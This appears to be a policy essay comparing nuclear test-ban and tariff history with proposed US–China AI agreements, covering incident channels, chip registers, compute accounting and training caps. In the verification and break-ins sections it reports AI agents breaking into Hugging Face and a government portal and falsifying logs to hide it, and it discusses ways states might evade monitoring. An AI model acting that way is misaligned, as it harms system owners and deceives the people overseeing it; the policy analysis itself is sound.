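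New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes a later book in which Vaynman gives domestic change a larger role. She argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. That may help explain why so many agreements with inspections followed Gorbachev's rise.

### Which parts come first

If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments will first limit the activities they can monitor without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, which only inspectors could have tracked closely.

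The Allies had used such inspections successfully in defeated Germany. But Britain would not accept them at home, because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France depended on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, so exposing the shortage might have weakened the alliances that were keeping the peace.

Activities that need inspectors should come next, but only at sites with few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors would check the first mainly by visiting a few large plants, but for the second they might have to search many military bases for small-scale work that looks like ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran reflects this difference, since it provided close monitoring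 of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

A technology's place in the civilian economy also affects how hard it is to limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how closely the two are integrated. Daley explains that missiles in silos are easy to pick out, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, in a building full of commercial secrets. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more that they were not meant to see when the uses are closely integrated, so a technology with both problems is the hardest to limit.

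The test ban mostly follows this pattern. Nobody could monitor tests in space well in 1963, but banning them is still consistent with the theory, because testing there was difficult enough to keep the temptation to cheat low.

The ban on biological weapons is harder to explain, since it had neither effective outside monitoring nor inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's theory allows for such an agreement if neither side has much to gain by cheating, and Britain and the United States believed this was true of biological weapons. The secret Soviet programme suggests that Soviet leaders disagreed. States can therefore make agreements that don't meet the theory's conditions, though they may not keep them.

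A wider agreement can also require closer monitoring of the same activity. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to check than a limit of zero. Ten hidden weapons hardly matter when both sides have a hundred, but they may be decisive when the other side has none. Even an excellent system for checking a partial limit may therefore be inadequate for a total ban.

This is why the fall in inspection costs in the worked example can't be taken for granted. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I partly to satellites, since talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, when each side could see less of the other's forces. But monitoring that is cheaper to operate can still be harder for the inspected country to accept. Daley warns that better analysis can also extract more secrets from the same data, which makes that country more reluctant to share it.

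### Testing the idea on tariffs

Each member of the World Trade Organization must normally charge all other members the same tariff on a product, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariff. The rules make an exception for preferential agreements, in which some members charge each other less. Economists have argued for decades about whether these partial agreements are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for worldwide trade liberalisation.

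Theory has not settled whether partial trade agreements help or hinder wider liberalisation. The survey *Preferential Trade Liberalization* covers models with each result, and some in which the answer depends on timing. In these, free-trade areas, whose members keep separate tariffs on outsiders, hinder wider liberalisation at first but help it in the long run. Customs unions, whose members share a single external tariff, help at first but hinder it in the long run.

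Limão's *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (2006) provided the first systematic evidence, using detailed data on American tariffs. It compares the cuts in general (MFN) tariffs that the United States agreed to in the Uruguay Round, the worldwide trade talks of 1986–94, on products with and without preferential imports. Limão found that the cuts were smaller on products the United States was already importing under preferential agreements, as expected if preferences hindered wider liberalization. He also found evidence that American cuts depended partly on what other countries offered in return.

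A study of Latin America reached the opposite conclusion. Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does regionalism affect trade liberalization toward non-members?*, followed tariffs in ten countries from 1990 to 2001, industry by industry. They found that after a government in a free-trade area reduced a tariff for its partners, its tariff on outsiders fell as well, and fell further when those partners were important suppliers. They found no such effect in customs unions. In a column for VoxEU, they concluded that neither kind of agreement had made countries more protectionist towards outsiders.

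These studies have a great advantage over comparisons of arms treaties because they can compare products within one country, where a change of government or a general turn towards free trade affects both groups. Some doubt remains, because a government may decide to open a particular industry to everyone and start with its neighbours. Preferences would then come before wider tariff cuts without causing them, just as the 1963 test ban came before later agreements that improved relations might have produced anyway.

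### Why the tariff results differ

The two studies measured different decisions. The American cuts were to bound tariffs, the legal maximum that a country promises not to exceed, and the United States negotiated them with other governments. The Latin American study used applied tariffs, the rates that customs officers charge, which a government can usually lower without negotiating with other governments.

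The governments also had different reasons for granting preferences. In a theoretical paper, *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block for Multilateral Liberalization?* (2006), Limão considers a country that offers another country lower tariffs in return for cooperation on other matters, such as labour standards or intellectual property. The offer is valuable only while other exporters face higher tariffs. If the country cuts its tariffs for everyone, it can no longer threaten to withdraw the advantage, so it has a reason to keep its general tariffs high.

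This explanation is plausible for the United States, a rich country that wanted cooperation on other subjects from smaller partners, but less plausible for agreements among Latin American neighbours, who mostly wanted access to each other's markets. Preferences could cost these neighbours money. When only outsiders pay a tariff, importers may buy from a partner even if an outsider's goods are cheaper to produce, and the government loses the tariff revenue. A government can reduce this loss by lowering its tariff on outsiders too, but members of a customs union cannot do so individually because they set that tariff together.

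Karacaovali and Limão, in *The Clash of Liberalizations*, examined the tariffs the European Union negotiated in the last two worldwide trade rounds. They found that several of the EU's preferential agreements had slowed its wider liberalisation, which is consistent with Limão's results for the United States. In their model, this does not happen when a country joins a customs union whose members transfer money to one another, because a government can then reward its partner with money instead of a protected advantage. Researchers have since found agreements elsewhere that helped wider liberalisation ("building blocks") and others that hindered it ("stumbling blocks"), so neither result seems to hold generally.

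Tariffs are an imperfect guide to arms control. Governments publish them, no country has to admit foreign inspectors to prove that it has lowered one, and a slightly higher tariff does not threaten a country's survival. A government can also benefit from opening its market alone, whereas most governments would stop nuclear tests only if their rivals did. Even so, the reason the results differ seems likely to apply outside trade. The partial agreements in the American case gave a government an advantage that a wider agreement would have removed, while those in Latin America left governments with a cost that a wider opening could reduce.

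The 1963 treaty looks more like the American case, because a full ban would have ended the underground testing that the partial ban had left to the weapons laboratories. A full ban would also have removed the extra expense of testing underground, but that expense was too small to matter to the United States. The ozone agreement, by contrast, gave the makers of CFC substitutes a reason to want wider limits.

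## Narrow AI agreements proposed so far and what can be verified

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI's risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit any part of AI development. Researchers have proposed more demanding first steps, which the table ranks roughly by how much checking each would need.

| First step | What each side would promise | Checking | Status in late 2026 |
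|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | To warn the other of serious AI incidents | None planned | US–China channel announced in September 2026 |
| Human control of military decisions | To keep people in charge | No known method | Nuclear statement of 2024; wider oral agreement reported in November 2026 |
| Register of chips and data centres | To report where its advanced chips are | Counting chips on site | Proposal |
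| Declared training runs | To announce large runs in advance | Chip counts plus evidence of what the chips are doing | Proposal |
| Monitored caps | To stay below a fixed size or stop when told to | The same, with less room for error | Proposal |

The negotiators of 1963 started with the tests they could detect, but governments are starting at the top of this list because neither side loses much if the other breaks the agreement.

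### Incident notification

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold formal talks on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping adopted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later.

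The official American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's two substantive sentences. The two governments established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to machines smarter than people.

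Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), China's official account, lists the same two agreements but calls the subject AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). China's summary of the leaders' talks went a little further than either list. Xi told Trump that the two countries could also "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

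In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as still being set up. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

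Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job.

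Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into computers in either country. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke without permission into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

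A government would find it hard to check whether another was keeping a promise to report AI incidents. The victims of an AI agent's attack on a foreign hospital would know about it anyway, but outsiders may never hear about something that goes wrong inside a laboratory. Early warning would be most useful for these hidden incidents.

War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal of defence policy, points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI work. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce the risk of an accidental crisis by making rivals more transparent to each other. The test ban was much stronger because it set a binding limit that each party could check from outside.

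The closer parallel from 1963 is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments added permanent centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. A channel like this can be useful for decades without limiting any weapon, but it is also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information it had promised other European states under a similar voluntary arrangement.

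### Human control of military decisions

In 2024 the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Trump and Xi may have widened this promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

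VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes only its reaffirmation that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations". So far, Bessent is the only source for the exact terms.

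Even a written version of the promise would be nearly impossible to check. A foreign observer cannot see whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a machine recommended, and engineers could change the software the day after an inspection. It would also need a definition of "major". Meanwhile, neither army has to change much to keep the promise. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, and nothing in Bessent's account conflicts with that.

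The promise to keep humans in charge may also fail to address part of the danger. War on the Rocks warns about AI that advises commanders as well as AI that replaces them. In simulated crises, some language models have tended to recommend using nuclear weapons. In spring 2026 a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, even though a human was presumably in charge throughout.

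### Registers of chips and data centres

A register of advanced chips would be the first step on the list that needs real verification. The later steps depend on it, because monitors cannot tell how the chips are being used unless they know where the chips are. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In the simpler method, each country reports its chips, and inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start immediately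 if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

The other method checks a chip's location remotely. The chip exchanges messages with servers in known places, and the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so this method needs chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

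Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, especially as developers get better at spreading one training run over several sites. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, but monitoring new production would miss the chips already sold. In a later MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since each government would assume the other was hiding some of its chips.

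A register also gives little information about who is using the chips. On 16 November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A register that recorded only each chip's location would have attributed those companies' work to the country hosting the data centre.

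### Daley's case of declared training runs

Daley describes a more ambitious agreement in detail. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a specified amount of computation on covered chips. They could train models of any size, but a run above the threshold would be a violation unless the developer had declared it and monitors were watching it.

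National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show whether anyone has altered them. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for access to the site under agreed rules to protect secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

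This would give each side warning, so that neither would be surprised by a far more powerful model the other had trained in secret. Daley says this is worth having only if both governments expect to go on competing and neither thinks a small lead could become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to join. Trump seemed to take that position in September, when he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

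The timing of detection matters more for AI training than it did for nuclear tests. A seismologist who identifies an explosion a week late still catches the violation before the tester can do much with the results. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours, and Daley says that detecting a training run after that is too late to serve as a warning. His regime would therefore need evidence during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in stages, from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets.

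The monitors would also learn things they were not meant to know, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control generally. The cluster that trains a commercial chatbot may also do intelligence work. Records of its use could show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even a series of summaries may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means the inspected country can confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this could be done against a determined state.

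### How monitors could check a training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Monitors have to confirm that operators' declared uses of chips are accurate, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. Their working paper, most of whose authors were at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

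The check would begin with the chip inventory. Training computation is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. If monitors know how many chips a site has and how fast they are, they can work out the most computation the site could have done in a month. They can then exclude sites too small to matter, although this is riskier if operators link many small sites together.

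Satellite images and power data help test whether a declared chip inventory is complete. A large data centre is a visible industrial building with its own substations and cooling equipment. If it draws much more electricity than its declared chips need, the inventory is incomplete. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. Neither images nor power data show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

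To check whether chips were used for a forbidden run, monitors need the operator's logs. The operator would list every job the chips had done and how long each took, and the jobs should add up to the total time available. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It is meant to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for such a run.

A rough calculation shows how precise the accounting would have to be. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a site with 20,000 of them has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, each worth about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Suppose inspectors can reliably account for 95 per cent of those hours from the logs. The other 5 per cent would be enough for a secret run of about 10^24 FLOP every month, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight years. Monitoring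 this precise could therefore be enough to verify a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^24.

Logs can also be false, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed. To test them, monitors could repeat parts of a job. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so monitors could start from one copy, run the declared code and data, and check whether this produces the next copy. They would need a computing centre that both countries trusted to keep the model secret, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Developers might also design code or data to fool the test.

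Inspectors on site could do some of this without seeing any code. For example, they could limit the cables between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions mostly send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links but a slow connection to the outside could serve customers but would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit connections this way with small changes to existing technology, given physical access to the chips.

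The most precise method would be hardware attestation, in which the chip keeps a signed record of its work. In principle, the record could prove that a run stayed below the limit without revealing anything else about it. This would work only if the chip recorded its work accurately, and neither government would readily trust chips that the other's companies had designed or made.

None of these methods will find an undeclared cluster that hasn't been spotted in satellite images. To find one, governments would rely mainly on people, such as staff who report violations, engineers they interview, and their own spies.

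### What works today and what needs development

Baker and colleagues sort these methods into six layers. Each layer could in theory verify an agreement alone, and using them together would protect against the failure of any one. The table combines their assessment with Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Layer | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | Basic versions are common, but states could probably get round them |
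| Devices that read data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | One version possible in under two years |
| Sensors measuring power and similar signals, with re-running of jobs | Needs computing centres both sides trust | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Some people lie well | Could start soon |
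| National intelligence | Adversarial, and hard to share with third parties | Already available |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two years to design and test one kind of tamper-resistant processor, which sits beside an AI chip, monitors it and can be added to chips already in use. Installation would follow. They said that most of the other methods they reviewed would need years of research. Baker and colleagues gave no date in July 2025. They found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified, but expected states to be able to defeat the chip-based and device-based layers until much more work had been done. They called for investment, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the systems.

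A government that wanted to verify an AI agreement next year could use chip counts, cameras, inspectors, interviews and informers, which is more than Kennedy had for underground tests. These could verify a register of chips fairly well. They would give weaker assurance about declared training runs, because inspectors who count chips learn very little about what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. They are probably right technically, but this depends on the two governments accepting the kind of visits that Khrushchev refused.

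Opponents of an agreement could also exaggerate the remaining doubts. Daley describes a dispute over muffling, in which a tester sets off a bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. Muffling was possible but would have been difficult, and opponents of a full test ban assumed the easiest case. Daley expects the same argument over hidden or divided training runs. He proposes that experts from both sides test evasion methods under agreed conditions before either government fixes its negotiating position.

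### Caps and pauses

The most demanding proposals would let an outside body stop a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a "conditional" treaty. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's security against theft and how the company is managed. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

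The training compute thresholds proposed in the review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Domestic rules have mostly been looser. The European Union applies extra duties above 10^25 FLOP, and an order by President Biden, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

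The power to pause depends on tests that researchers consider immature. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that scores well might still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Two governments could therefore accept the same test results but disagree about whether to pause.

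Testers would also have to be sure they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggested running the test in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. This could also confirm that the company later releases the same model that was tested. They expected simple versions soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

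The MIRI proposal, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to a comprehensive agreement. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much compute. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

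Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. Under the same assumptions as above, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but 18 days to reach 10^22. An unmonitored group of 16 chips could therefore carry out runs that are supposed to need approval. A hundred such groups could reach the banned level in 18 days if their owners found an efficient way to link them.

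Unlike nearly every other proposal on the list, the plan by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation would become less effective as research continued. The plan would ban work that advances general AI or would undermine verification. Counting chips would not help enforce this ban, because researchers can come up with ideas without using a data centre. Enforcement would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and on the relatively small number of people with the necessary skills, which Scher and colleagues estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

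The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. They also concede that the political will for the full agreement does not exist, so they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures.

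## What the evidence implies for a narrow AI agreement

The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is as strict today as it was in 1963, but a cap on the computation used to train AI models would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. This makes displacement a more serious problem for AI than it was for nuclear testing.

### Where development would move

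Under a training cap, developers could still improve their algorithms, use more computation for inference (when a model answers questions), or split one training run across many small sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists all three among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of a halt even if they don't want one now.

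A developer could split a training run across small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. AI companies and smaller groups already publish methods for doing this efficiently. Governments could limit the memory or the number of chips in unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. But lower limits would bring many more small users under inspection, and a competent adversary might disguise the transfers.

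Some models give better answers when they work on a question for longer. Daley points out that this can add capabilities without further training, so a cap on training would not cover them. Barnett is less worried if a dangerous amount of inference would need a large cluster, because monitors would already be watching that cluster. But for ordinary use, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

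Better algorithms are the biggest problem because they would weaken the AI cap itself. A developer with a more efficient algorithm could obey the cap and still build the kind of model that negotiators had wanted to prevent. By contrast, the 1963 ban on exploding bombs in the air remained just as effective however many the superpowers exploded underground. Better algorithms also produce no signal that outsiders could measure, unlike underground explosions, which seismologists could study.

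Companies have already begun shifting to methods that use less computation because computation is expensive, and a cap on it would give them another reason to do so. The shift to underground nuclear testing had likewise begun before the 1963 test ban.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less computation developers need each year to train a model of the same capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three to four times less. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

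Some other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, gives a best guess of 10 times a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023–25 and forecasts about 20 times over the following year. At the low end, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2.23 times a year from the results of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which examines individual changes in model design.

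Suppose governments adopt MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP and never change it. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the cap will produce a model that would have needed 10^24 × *g*^*t* FLOP when the cap was adopted. The table gives the results.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Worth of a 10^24 run after 1 year | After 3 years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
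|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 3.5 | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^25 | 10^27 | 2 years |
| 20 | MIRI, expected | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |
| 60 | MIRI, highest | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 years |

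After a hundredfold gain, a training run at the cap would match one that needed 10^26 FLOP when the agreement began, the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report. A model that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need 10^22. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's plan lets owners keep unmonitored could train it in 18 days, on the assumptions used earlier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes that the same chips run faster, which would cut the time to about a week.

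The cap would also be looser by the time it took effect, which MIRI imagines would be one or two years after it published the proposal. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, that delay alone would let a training run at the cap achieve what would have taken 10 to 100 times as much compute at publication.

### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for the yearly gain runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, so a hundredfold gain could take anywhere from 14 months to more than six and a half years. The estimate is hard to narrow mainly because data are scarce. Researchers need to know when each model came out, how capable it is and how much computation its developer used, and companies often keep the computation figure secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found yearly gains between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about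 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable. Developers can also tune models to score well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

MIRI's high figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. This is initially the right measure for a cap set below the best existing models, but it may not apply to capabilities that nobody has reached.

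The cap might also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the improvement it measures to two changes: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In small experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, much of the apparent yearly gain comes from spending more on computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gains would have been much smaller without growth in computation.

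Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the most important past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. A cap that kept every run small might therefore prevent researchers from finding the next major advance.

But there are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments behind the 88 per cent figure stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Developers can also use a large model to train a small one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. MIRI's plan would let people keep using models trained above the cap, so developers could use those models to get more out of small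 training runs unless inspectors stopped them.

A fixed cap might remain useful for a few years, but negotiators could not count on more than one or two. The test ban's negotiators had no comparable problem.

### Break-ins and the demand for limits

Break-ins by AI agents have given people a harm they can picture, somewhat as fallout from nuclear testing did. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the issue drew attention after OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. Similar reports about other laboratories followed.

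An incident channel would let a government learn of some of the break-ins sooner, but it would not stop them, and the victims would still suffer the damage. In this respect the channel resembles the weak landmine protocol of 1996 more than the 1963 treaty, so it gives campaigners little reason to stop campaigning.

Better security at AI companies could have an effect more like the treaty's, even without an international agreement. If developers learn to keep their agents from reaching outside systems, news stories about such incidents will stop while the models keep becoming more capable. That would be an improvement, as the end of fallout was, but it would remove the most vivid argument for wider limits.

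A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" sounds more ambitious than a hotline, so the channel could still create false hope, as the cheap measure did in the carbon-tax experiments. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Governments could reduce both risks by saying plainly that the channel doesn't limit anything.

Some of the present pressure for an agreement comes from the AI companies themselves, whereas the weapons laboratories of 1963 did not push for a test ban. Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment.

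This support is valuable but may not last. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as many already do against regulation, because their leaders believe in the technology and stand to gain from it. Even sincere supporters might be satisfied too early. If governments helped the companies put evaluators in place and coordinate with each other, some of the most influential people asking for limits would have much of what they wanted before any global agreement existed. The test-ban movement suffered badly when it lost its most committed members in a similar way.

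Complacency does not explain why governments are refusing wider limits now. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when President Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he was already reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while conceding that the technology had some negative aspects. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Complacency could do harm later, when a more willing president might need public support to overcome domestic opposition, as Carter did in 1978.

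Waiting for stronger public pressure is risky too. Barnett thinks people may come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives, which would make limits less popular whether or not governments had signed an agreement. Job losses or misuse could instead make limits more popular.

### What early monitoring would leave behind

The argument from momentum is stronger for a chip register than it was for the test ban. Air sampling could not detect a contained underground explosion, so monitoring the 1963 treaty gave inspectors little practice for a comprehensive one. Chip inventories, by contrast, would be useful at every later stage of AI agreements. Barnett argues that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

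Barnett would begin by locating existing chips and allowing new ones to work only once their location is verified. Governments would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. They would also control exports of chip-making equipment, so that chips still came from a few factories that monitors could watch. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stocks, and might have to host permanent inspectors. The United States and China could exchange some of this information, including the locations of major data centres.

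Most of these measures would give governments trained staff, tested equipment and a list of where the chips are, but would not stop anyone from training a model. The list is particularly valuable early on, because tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. Barnett classes the loss of hardware tracking as difficult to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

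Early monitoring would do more to develop equipment than to build trust. Under Kydd's model, an honest count of chips would reveal little about whether a government would obey a cap or a ban on research. Monitoring could make the next negotiation harder if inspectors learned too much about a country's military computing.

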